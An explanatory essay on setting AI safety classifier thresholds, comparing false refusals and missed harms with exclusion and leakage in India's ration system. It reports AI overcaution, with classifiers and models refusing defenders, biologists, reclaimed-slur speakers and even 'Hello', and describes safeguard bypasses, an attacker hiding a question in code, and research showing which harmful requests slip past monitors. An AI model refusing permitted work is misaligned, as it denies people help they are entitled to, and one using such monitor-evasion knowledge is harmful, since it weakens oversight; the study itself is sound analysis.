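# Setting safety classifier thresholds when false refusals and missed harms fall on different groups

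## The two errors, in welfare offices and in AI systems

A safety classifier is an automated system that scores requests to an AI model, or the model's answers, for harm. It is separate from the model's own training to refuse. The company that operates it sets a threshold, and the system blocks or reroutes requests that score above it. The system can make two kinds of mistake: it can block a legitimate request, which is a false refusal (also called a false positive or over-refusal), or let the model answer a harmful one, which is a missed harm (a false negative or under-refusal). These mistakes often affect different people. A false refusal may deny a student or a doctor an answer, while the victim of a missed harm may never have used an AI model.

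Governments that distribute food, pensions or wages have faced a version of this choice for much longer. A strict identity check keeps out impostors, but also some people who are entitled to the benefit. Economists have run field experiments on who loses when such checks become stricter, and some of their findings apply to AI.

### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a nurse asks Claude Fable 5, an AI model that the American company Anthropic released in June 2026, how soon after a contaminated meal botulinum toxin affects a patient's breathing and how small a dose is dangerous. A poisoner could type the same words. Anthropic described the model's safeguards in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A smaller AI system, trained on written rules about which biology content to allow or restrict, checks the question. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation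 with Fable models*, the check covers everything the model reads, including files and web search results. A patient chart that the nurse attached could therefore trigger a block even if the typed question would not.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), an audit of moderation systems, describes how Google's ShieldGemma classifier scores a text. The classifier takes in the text and a written policy, then computes the probability that the answer to whether the text violates the policy is "Yes" rather than "No". That probability is the score, and the usual threshold is 0.5. If the nurse's question scored 0.4 on a scale like this, it would pass at a threshold of 0.5 and fail at 0.3.

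When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, the user usually gets a fallback, or substitute response, from Claude Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities. Some blocked requests, such as attempts to extract Fable 5's hidden reasoning, get no fallback.

The outcome for this nurse also depends on the date of the question. At launch, Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. It retrained the classifier in August 2026, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Most clinical questions should now get through, but toxicology is still on the list of subjects that fall back, and a nurse's question about a toxin belongs to both categories.

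### What moving the threshold does

Take five requests with invented scores:

- a pupil's question about cell division, 0.05
- the nurse's question, 0.4
- a poisoner posing as a pharmacy student, 0.55
- a vaccine researcher's question about growing a virus, 0.7
- an open request for help with a weapon, 0.95

At a threshold of 0.5, the system blocks the last three, which makes one false refusal (the researcher) and no missed harm. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 adds the nurse to the false refusals. It blocks no additional harmful request among these five, though it would stop a poisoner who disguised the request better. At 0.6, the poisoner gets an answer and the researcher still does not. At 0.8, both get answers. No threshold lets the researcher through and stops the poisoner, because the poisoner's score is lower. Only a classifier that scored the researcher below the poisoner could do that,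 which is why Anthropic's August update involved new rules and new training data as well as a new boundary.

Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for requests that are very likely harmless but that the classifier blocks anyway so that fewer harmful ones get through. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The document also describes how the company responded after Amazon researchers found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops the technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted that it would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

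A company can choose a threshold by first deciding how many false refusals it will tolerate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of several Anthropic classifiers so that they refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot exchanges. They then measured how well attackers did against those classifiers. A company could also start from how serious a missed harm is compared with a false refusal.

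### Blocks by a classifier and refusals by the model

A request can also fail because the main model declines it. Developers can tell this from a classifier block because, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a block arrives as a special stop signal and a refusal by the model arrives as ordinary text. An operator can change a classifier's threshold directly, but changing a habit the model acquired in training takes new training or new instructions.

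Published refusal rates can reflect blocks on the path to a model or refusals by the model itself. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) put 141 protein-design prompts to 19 models. It found that 99.8% of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, and concluded that most were blocks on the path to the model rather than case-by-case reasoning by it. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) searched the text of models' replies for refusal phrases, so its results mainly concern the models' own behaviour. Such results show whom a cautious system tends to turn away, but they do not give the error rate of any classifier threshold.

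### The ration shop

India's Public Distribution System sells subsidised grain to poor households through more than 527,000 ration shops. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) explains that a 2013 law entitles each member of an eligible household to 5 kg of grain a month, at 80 to 90% below the market price. The government sends the grain to a dealer, and the household collects it with a ration card and, where the state requires one, a fingerprint scan.

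An exclusion error occurs when an eligible person does not get a benefit, as when a fingerprint scanner fails to match a grandmother's worn fingertip and the family goes home with nothing. Leakage is the value of benefits that does not reach the intended recipients, through fraud, diversion or payment to ineligible people. Muralidharan and colleagues measured both exclusion errors and leakage in a large experiment in the state of Jharkhand. They calculate leakage as the value the government disburses minus the value beneficiaries receive. If a dealer hands over 20 kg out of 25 kg and sells the other 5 kg on the open market, leakage is one fifth.

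In welfare, a dealer can make both errors at once by turning away an eligible family and selling its entire 25 kg ration to someone else. AI has no close counterpart, since wrongly blocking a nurse's question does not give the answer to a poisoner.

Checks can also burden honest people without excluding them. *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022), a review of a decade of reforms, includes transaction costs, such as the extra trips a family makes before the scanner works. A user who rewords a blocked question three times bears a similar burden.

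| | Ration shop | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The check | Fingerprint scan or ration card | Safety classifier |
| How strict it is | Proof of identity the rule demands | Threshold |
| Honest person turned away | Exclusion error | False refusal |
| Failure the check should prevent | Leakage | Missed harm |
| Substitute after a failed check | Fallback, such as a fingerprint on paper | Fallback, such as a weaker model's answer |
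| Special route for legitimate people | Override: a trusted official vouches for the person | Verified access: looser thresholds after a check of identity and purpose |
| Correction of a wrong decision | Appeal | Appeal |

The special routes in welfare offices and AI systems correspond only loosely. An override lets the shop serve a person after the automatic check has failed, whereas verified access is granted before the request. Verification matters because simply claiming a role may not help. Campbell and colleagues found that models refused 21.8% of requests in which the user stated a legitimate role, such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side in a security exercise), compared with 11.6% of other requests. An appeal is a request by the affected person for someone to review a decision and reverse it if it was wrong.

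### Who bears each error

In biology, false refusals fall on researchers, drug developers and clinicians. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. The missed harms could fall on anyone within reach of a biological weapon. The public has much more evidence about the refusals than about the harms. Outsiders can count refusals by sending prompts, but Anthropic's case for strictness is based on its own assessment that the model could give a malicious actor significant help.

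Cybersecurity has the same split, but attack and defence are often the same activity. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Testing whether one can break into a system is high-risk dual use, and Fable 5's classifiers aim to block it even though security professionals do it daily. Much low-risk work falls within the safety margin. Campbell and colleagues studied 2,390 real requests from student teams defending live networks in a national competition. Models refused 12.2% of them, and 43.8% of those about system hardening, which means closing off weak points before an attack. The models date from 2024, so the rates may no longer hold. Whatever the current rates, the researchers point out that refusals affect defenders but not attackers who use unrestricted tools.

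To protect minors, a classifier scores accounts instead of requests. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 from signals such as the times of day when the account is active. When the model is unsure, the user gets the teenage version. An adult can regain full access by sending a selfie to an identity-checking company, but TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some object to handing over more personal data to correct someone else's mistake. When the system takes a minor for an adult, any missed harm falls on that user. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in March 2026 that this happened in roughly 12% of cases involving minors. Across some 100 million under-age weekly users, that rate would mean about 12 million young people.

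With hateful and sexual content, one group can suffer both errors. People who have reclaimed a slur, and use it among themselves with pride or affection, are also the people others attack with it. Chance and Chang tested nine systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs, and all nine failed most on language reclaimed within Black communities. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that one language model wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of the 13 errors on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs. How much hate the models missed also varied with the group under attack, even when the sentences were otherwise identical.

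*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested three classifiers on sentences from the web. Each flagged mentions of transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of people who are not transgender. This difference alone doesn't establish error, since more of the sentences about transgender people might have been harmful. But two annotators reviewed a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 91.3% of what the classifiers flagged. The sample deliberately favoured disputed cases, so that share probably overstates the error in ordinary text. The paper also cites earlier work showing that lists of banned sexual words remove harmless material by queer people and sex educators.

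| Area | Who bears false refusals | Who bears missed harms |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Researchers, drug developers, clinicians, students | Anyone a weapon or poison could reach |
| Cybersecurity | Defenders, security students, programmers | Owners of attacked systems and the people who rely on them |
| Protection of minors | Adults placed in the teenage version | Minors taken for adults |
| Hateful or sexual content | Speakers who reclaim slurs, transgender people, sex educators | Targets of hate and people exposed to abusive material |

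### Why most blocked people can be innocent

Even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones when the base rate is low. The base rate is the share of all requests, or of one group's requests, that are harmful. Suppose that 10 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest. On average, it blocks 9.5 harmful requests and about 500 harmless ones, so about 98% of the requests it blocks are harmless.

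Let *b* be the base rate of harmful requests, *c* the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches and *f* the share of harmless ones that it blocks. The harmless share of blocked requests is then *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *cb*]. If 1,000 of the million requests were harmful instead of 10, the same classifier would catch 950 of them and still block about 500 harmless ones, so the harmless share would fall to about a third.

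The count is an illustration with an invented base rate. The other two figures come from different generations of Anthropic's classifiers, so the count doesn't measure any working system. The first generation blocked 95% of attacks in tests, and the second refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real use. An innocent share of 98% also doesn't prove that the threshold is too strict. Making five hundred people reword a question may be justified if it stops nine serious attacks, but not if it stops only nine rude jokes.

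An overall rate of 0.05% can also hide a much higher rate for a small group. If biologists sent 2,000 of the million requests and received 400 of the 500 false refusals, the system would block one in five of their requests, and almost nobody else would notice.

### Where the comparison with welfare is weak

A welfare office has stronger reasons than an AI company to avoid turning away people it should serve. A household that qualifies for rations has a legal right to them, while a user of an AI model mostly has a contract with a company that reserves the right to restrict what it offers. Losing rations can also do graver harm than most false refusals. Muralidharan and colleagues mention press reports of starvation deaths in households that lost their rations because they could not link an identity number to their card.

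Missed harms can be much larger in AI systems than in welfare programmes, which is a reason for stricter thresholds. A diverted sack of grain leaves less for others, but the programme loses only about the price of the sack. A missed harm in biology has no such limit. Anthropic justified its launch settings by saying that misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". Not all missed harms are that serious. When the company examined the Amazon report, every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability, so the bypass had given an attacker almost nothing new.

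Attackers also retry and adapt. If a classifier stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has a 40% chance of getting through. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failure and companies can look for patterns of repeated misuse. An attacker whose question is refused might, for instance, scatter it across computer code. Cunningham and colleagues describe tests of an earlier Anthropic system in which attackers sent 695,000 queries and found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities. Dishonest ration dealers also look for ways around a new check, but much more slowly, so one month's catch rate is a weaker guide to the next month's for an AI classifier than for a fingerprint scanner.

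A user refused by one AI model may be able to get an answer from another. A family that the ration shop turns away must pay five to ten times as much on the open market, whereas a biologist can put the same question to another company's model. Weidener and colleagues found that strict refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across models. Some of those refusals were presumably right, since a third of the prompts involved toxins or the most tightly controlled pathogens. Having other providers makes a false refusal less harmful, at least for people who know about the alternatives and whose employers allow them. It also weakens the case for strictness, because attackers can switch too. The researchers wrote 15 prompts that any well-behaved model should refuse, and three of the 19 models refused them only about 1% of the time.

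## Checking that a stricter screen prevents the harm

A lower threshold usually means more false refusals, but whether it also prevents harm depends on what causes the harm. The Indian state of Jharkhand introduced a stricter identity check at its ration shops when identity fraud was only a small part of its problem, and an experiment measured the effects.

### Fingerprints at the ration shop

Ration dealers in Jharkhand used to record their sales in ledgers that officials rarely inspected. The state then gave them machines that check a customer's fingerprint against the record for their Aadhaar number, the twelve-digit identity number that India issues to residents. Muralidharan and colleagues studied the first phase of this reform. Of 132 sub-districts, 87 were randomly chosen to get the machines first, and the other 45 served as a control group until they got them in May 2017. The researchers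 tracked a panel of 3,840 beneficiaries. Because the order was random, the machines are the most likely cause of any large difference between the groups.

In the control group, 20% of the benefits' value leaked. But at most 3% of beneficiaries were "ghosts", names on the list that belonged to no real person. Even if dealers stole every ghost's ration, that would account for only about 3 of the 20 percentage points.

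In a 2020 article on Ideas for India, a policy website, the economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors described where the rest went. Sometimes the dealer gave a family less than its due and kept the remainder. The machine could not detect this because the family and its fingerprint were genuine. At other times a family got nothing that month and the dealer recorded a sale anyway. The machines made such false entries harder, but the state still supplied each shop according to the number of cards registered there, regardless of how much grain the shop handed out. A dealer could therefore keep whatever a family failed to collect.

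Leakage did not fall. The cost to beneficiaries of collecting their rations rose by 17%, and the share who received nothing rose by 2.4 percentage points, or nearly 300,000 people across the areas with machines. The 2.4-point estimate is uncertain. If the machines made no difference, chance would produce a change this large in fewer than one experiment in ten (p < 0.1), but many researchers require fewer than one in twenty.

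The losses fell mainly on households whose ration cards had no linked Aadhaar number when the study began. They made up 23% of all households, and the value of their benefits dropped by about 10%. If the whole 2.4-point rise occurred in this group, roughly one in ten of them received no rations. These households tended to be poorer, less educated and of lower caste than others, and the state provided no manual override for people whose fingerprints failed.

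Drèze and his co-authors had already reached the same verdict, calling the reform "pain without gain" after surveying 890 randomly selected households in 32 villages in June 2017. Kotwal and Ramaswami (2018), in *Aadhaar that doesn’t exclude*, report that the survey found exclusion errors as high as 20% in areas where every sale required a fingerprint. That figure is the total exclusion rate, whereas the 2.4 points are the increase that the experiment traced to the machines. Because the survey had no randomised control group, it cannot show how many of those families would have missed out anyway.

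The two teams agree about the fingerprint check on its own but disagree about what followed. Muralidharan and colleagues report that corruption fell over the reforms as a whole, but only after the state used the machines' records to cut grain supplies to shops. Drèze and his co-authors regard that episode as another failure.

Jharkhand had already reduced theft by other means. Surveys between 2001 and 2008 put leakage at 80 to 85%, so most of the fall to 20% came before fingerprint machines arrived. Drèze and his co-authors credit measures such as teaching households what they were entitled to, and publishing and computerising records. These measures reduced both theft and exclusion. A company considering a lower threshold also has alternatives, such as a better classifier, which can reduce both false refusals and missed harms.

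### From the ration shop to the classifier

Suppose a lower threshold blocks 1,000 more requests a month, and reviewers judge 40 of them harmful. The main model would have refused 25 of the 40 anyway. Of the other 15, nine are for help that people could get just as well from a free model. Of the remaining six, four come from people who could not have done anything dangerous with the answer. The lower threshold therefore makes a difference in two cases and adds 960 false refusals.

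These numbers are invented, and preventing two cases may be enough to justify the stricter screen if they involve weapons. But a company that reported 40 harmful requests stopped would be making Jharkhand's mistake of counting what the check catches instead of the harm it prevents. Researchers have studied each of the three subtractions in the example, but the quality of the evidence varies widely.

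### Requests the model would have refused anyway

A block prevents an answer only if the model would otherwise have given one. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured how often safety classifiers block requests the model would have answered. The study used 647 harmful requests from three public test sets, each in three versions with different wording but the same intent. Karne sent every version to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, eight times and counted a version as answered if the model complied at least once.

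Seven classifiers, which Karne calls monitors, then scored the same requests. Four read only the text of a request, and the other three read the model's internal activity while it processes the request. Karne set each threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat messages, which makes their catch rates comparable. For 344 requests, the model refused one version and answered another. Two independent graders agreed that the model had given at least one harmful answer to 297 of them, so most were real failures.

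The table gives the catch rates for the version the model answered most often, and how many of the 344 requests passed each monitor and got an answer.

| Monitor | Caught, of requests the model refused | Caught, of requests the model answered | Missed, out of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |
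| Linear probe (internal) | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe (internal) | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard (internal) | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Every monitor did 1.1 to 6.4 times better on requests that the model refused than on those it didn't. The monitors and the model tend to miss the same requests. This is easy to overlook because most of these monitors score well on the usual measure of how well a classifier separates harmful from harmless text.

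A stricter threshold helped only somewhat. Karne recalibrated the four text monitors to flag between 0.1% and 10% of harmless messages. On average, the monitors caught refused requests 3.5 times as often as answered ones at the 0.1% setting and 1.7 times as often at the 10% setting. Even at 10%, they let through more than a third of the 344.

Combining monitors did not solve the problem either. The best pair missed 108 harmful requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone, but it also flagged 1.8% of harmless messages. At that false refusal rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116, so nearly all the improvement came from blocking more messages. All seven monitors together, held to the original 1% false refusal rate, missed 184, which is worse than the best single monitor.

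Retraining worked much better. When Karne trained Qwen3Guard on all three versions of each request, its catch rate on answered requests rose from 24% to 98%, but it also flagged more harmless text. When matched harmless examples were added to the training data, the catch rate was 89%. Training on harmless requests from an over-refusal test set, a more obvious remedy for false refusals, undid all the gains on other test sets. An operator who retrains a classifier to reduce false refusals should therefore measure missed harms again afterwards.

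A catch can have some value even if the model would have refused anyway, though Karne holds that it adds nothing. A block leaves a record, and a company can use repeated blocks to find an account worth investigating. A model that refuses eight times may also comply on a later attempt. But the company doesn't need to turn the user away to get either benefit, since it can log a high score without blocking the request.

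The numbers may not apply to commercial systems. Karne found the same pattern with a second open model but tested only public monitors, whereas Anthropic trains classifiers specifically for biology and cybersecurity and tests them against determined attackers. A company can still use the method on its own system by running its harmful test requests through the model with the classifier off, keeping those that get a harmful answer, and comparing the old and new thresholds on that subset. If a lower threshold catches 100 more of 1,000 test requests, but the model would have given a harmful answer to only 10 of those, the benefit to weigh against the extra false refusals is 10 prevented harmful answers.

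### Help that is available elsewhere

In Jharkhand, a dealer who could not invent a customer could still give a real one less than they were owed. Similarly, an attacker blocked by one company can try another model. Open-weight models are the hardest to control because anyone can download, run and modify their parameters. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, and that nobody can recall the copies. A threshold on a closed model therefore restricts access only to abilities that open-weight models still lack.

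Several groups have estimated the size of that difference, usually as the age of the closed model that the best open one can match. For cybersecurity, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave a lag of 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The open model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short tasks as a closed model released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI regards the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

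In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the next version, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The newest result is from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November, matched a closed Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one.

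Open-weight models' lag behind the closed frontier is somewhat shorter on general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of four months for the first part of 2026, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3.

A lag of half a year can still matter a great deal, because it lets defenders repair weaknesses before attackers get equally good tools. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cybersecurity at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. A joint test with UK AISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), reached a similar conclusion about Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Defenders benefit from the lag only if they can use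 the closed models themselves, and a strict threshold may stop them. This is one of the main arguments for verified access in cybersecurity.

The argument from substitutes is therefore strong for tasks that open models already do well and weak for tasks that only the newest closed models can do. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3, an open model, turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Refusing a programmer's request for routine help with a known bug does little to hinder someone who can use GLM-5.3 instead. Because open models keep improving, a block that made sense when a closed model launched may protect very little six months later, while still causing false refusals.

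A company can check whether a stricter screen prevents the harm by giving the blocked tasks to weaker and open models, as Anthropic did after the Amazon report. The comparison should include the fallback model, because a blocked user loses only the difference between its answer and the screened model's.

If every company loosens its threshold because the others would answer anyway, the help becomes available everywhere, which makes each company's excuse true. The excuse is stronger when the help comes from an open-weight model, which no one can withdraw, than when it comes from a competitor's closed model, whose owner could still tighten its threshold.

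The cybersecurity estimates are also weak evidence about biology, and AISI warns against extending its results to other abilities. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports separate tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, which placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind two leading closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on cybersecurity and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the attack or dual-use biology tasks. However, Anthropic's case for its biology block concerns Fable 5, which is more capable than the two closed models tested.

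### Whether the help changes what people can do

An answer that exists nowhere else is still harmless if the person who gets it cannot use it. Researchers measure "uplift", which is how much better someone can do something dangerous with a model than with ordinary sources such as a search engine.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without human guidance on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks: growing cells,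 assembling DNA and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The companies' safety classifiers were off, and a perfect classifier could at best have removed whatever advantage the AI group had. If the models gave these users no advantage, no threshold would have made them less dangerous.

The trial does not rule out an advantage from AI. So few people finished that the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters, multiplying it by 2.6, or anything in between. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed. They calculate that, at the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

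Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the AI group did so about six days earlier. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Using a statistical model added after the fact to pool the tasks, the team estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

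The trial might have had a different result with better models. Participants could get usable instructions for growing cells, but in the DNA task the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A later model that avoids these errors would remove an obstacle that stopped many of the novices. People may also have become better at using AI since 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

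Anthropic reached a much more worrying conclusion about Fable 5 in August 2026, a year after the trial. It wrote that the model could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning capabilities that the person could not find anywhere else. The company says Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give operational support on others. It cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, which such models could accelerate.

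The trial and the announcement can both be right. A state programme employs trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, so undergraduates' failure is weak evidence of how they would do. Fable 5 is also roughly a year newer than most of the models in the trial.

Yet the trial does weaken one part of Anthropic's argument. Models from 2025 outscored experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, but novices who used them completed the central tasks no more often than novices without them. Outperforming experts on some tasks is therefore poor evidence that a model helps beginners. Anthropic's announcement includes no results from its capability assessments that outsiders could compare with the trial.

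Anthropic also had a reason for the broad block at launch that does not depend on the exact size of the uplift. A narrower classifier would have taken more research, and the company says waiting for it would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Biologists were no worse off with a model that refused biology questions than with no model, and everyone else got the model sooner. This justifies a broad block until the narrower classifier is ready.

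A further trial could measure the value of a threshold much more directly by comparing four groups: people with only the internet, people with the best open-weight model, people with a current closed model at a looser threshold, and people with the same model at a stricter one. The difference between the last two groups would show what the stricter threshold prevents, and the open-weight group would show how much of the help is available anyway. If success were as rare as in 2025, the trial would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

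## Measuring who is wrongly refused

To choose a threshold, a company needs to know how often its classifier refuses legitimate requests. An average across all users is not enough, because a few kinds of work account for most false refusals. Around the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic and several outside testers measured how often the model's safeguards diverted or refused requests, and their results ranged from 2% to nearly 100%.

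### Seven figures for one model

In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is per session, and a session can contain many requests. It also includes blocks of real attacks and of attempts to copy the model's abilities, so it is not a false refusal rate.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, tested Fable 5 before its release with Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback. About 8% of the tasks in its ten-benchmark Intelligence Index went to the fallback, and most of these were science questions. The share was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and 2% on GDPval-AA, which imitates office work.

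*Claude Fable 5* (2026), by Vals AI, another testing company, mentions a high refusal rate on biology and cybersecurity questions but gives no number. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Vals AI put the rate at nearly 100%. The article also says that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the long tasks in the Agents' Last Exam benchmark.

An individual also published a small test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. It used 120 multiple-choice questions, 15 from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a public collection of exam questions. Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43 of them (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The classifiers blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics.

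| Who measured | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Office-type tasks that went to the fallback | 2% |
| Anthropic | Sessions with at least one trigger, right or wrong | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks across ten benchmarks that went to the fallback | About 8% |
| Artificial Analysis | Questions in Humanity's Last Exam that went to the fallback | 9% |
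| Testers of Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks refused | About 35% |
| Individual tester | Exam questions blocked, in eight chosen subjects | 36% |
| Vals AI, as The Batch reports it | Biology and cybersecurity questions refused | Nearly 100% |

All seven figures can be accurate because they have different denominators. Suppose every session contains 20 requests and 5% of sessions trigger the classifier. The classifier blocks 0.25% of all requests if it blocks one request in each of those sessions, and 5% if it blocks every request in them. Anthropic's figure is compatible with either rate.

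The mix of subjects matters just as much. The individual tester's 36% would have been 72% without the four subjects that had no blocks, and about 10% with 20 more subjects that, like philosophy, had none. Vals AI's scores show the same effect. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures instead of using the fallback's answers, Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, so the classifiers must have stopped more than a third of those questions. The same change lowered the company's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

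Two of the results seem to conflict. Vals AI reportedly saw refusals on almost all cybersecurity questions, whereas none of the 15 computer security questions in the probe triggered a block. The most likely explanation is that the exam questions test knowledge of concepts, while Anthropic designed its cybersecurity classifiers to stop exploitation and other offensive tasks. If so, "cybersecurity" is too broad a category for a single refusal rate to be useful.

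Later measurements used other denominators. Artificial Analysis tested the updated Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and reported that the fallback had produced about 4% of the output tokens (the units of text that a model writes), a measure that gives longer answers more weight. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) counts tasks, and reports fallback on 23 of 267 (8.6%) in Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line.

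### A small group inside a large average

Anthropic's earlier classifiers had much lower published rates. Anthropic reports that the first generation of its Constitutional Classifiers raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38%, and that the second refused 0.05% of harmless queries during one month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of the improvement came from checking requests in two stages. The first check uses little compute and can be oversensitive, because it passes suspicious exchanges to a better classifier instead of refusing them.

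These figures are not comparable with the 5% for Fable 5, because they count harmless queries instead of sessions and because the older classifiers covered a narrow range of weapons topics, while Fable 5 launched with nearly all of biology blocked. The figures are also averages over everyone who used the model.

Suppose a classifier wrongly refuses 500 of 1,000,000 legitimate requests, or 0.05%. Life scientists send 20,000 of those requests and receive 400 of the refusals, so their false refusal rate is 2%. Everyone else receives 100 refusals on 980,000 requests, a rate of about 0.01%. The scientists' rate is almost 200 times as high.

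The overall rate of wrong refusals can also fall because a group that is often wrongly refused sends fewer requests. If half of the scientists' requests go to another company's model, the classifier receives 10,000 requests from scientists and wrongly refuses 200. The overall rate falls from 0.05% to 0.03%, although the classifier is no better. A company should therefore track how many requests each group sends as well as how many of them it refuses.

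A large average improvement can also do little for one group. After the August 2026 retraining, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, Anthropic still sent virology, toxicology and molecular design requests to the fallback, so patients, students and clinicians probably got most of the benefit. Virologists' refusal rate may have barely changed. The 85% figure doesn't show whether it did, because it compares two counts of fallbacks and doesn't account for how many biology requests each group made.

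### Naming the groups and collecting their requests

To measure rates by group, a company should first choose the groups, before it sees any results. If it compares 20 groups at the usual 95% level, it should expect about one to look unusual by chance alone. Occupation, language, dialect and stated identity are reasonable ways to divide users, and researchers have found differences in refusals for each.

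A company rarely knows a user's occupation, and sorting requests by topic instead can miss the people it most needs to find. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes what happened to Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling. When he used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Fable 5 switched to the fallback on the first turn of nearly every session, even for inputs like "Hello". The classifiers check everything the model reads, so material about diseases in the surrounding files may have triggered them. A company that sorted requests by topic would label the blocked "Hello" as small talk, and would notice the problem only if it also counted refusals by account.

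The next step is to collect legitimate requests from each group. Campbell and colleagues used prompts that student teams typed during a cyber defence competition. The organisers had authorised all the work, so the researchers did not have to guess whether a prompt came from an attacker. However, students under time pressure may not ask the same questions as a bank's security staff.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on Fable 5.1's testing, describes another method. The company sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. Using older models' traffic helps because people who use a strict model learn to avoid the questions it refuses, so those questions disappear from its logs. However, a language model that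 applies the company's own policy may share the classifier's mistakes about which requests are defensive.

### Labelling the requests and the responses

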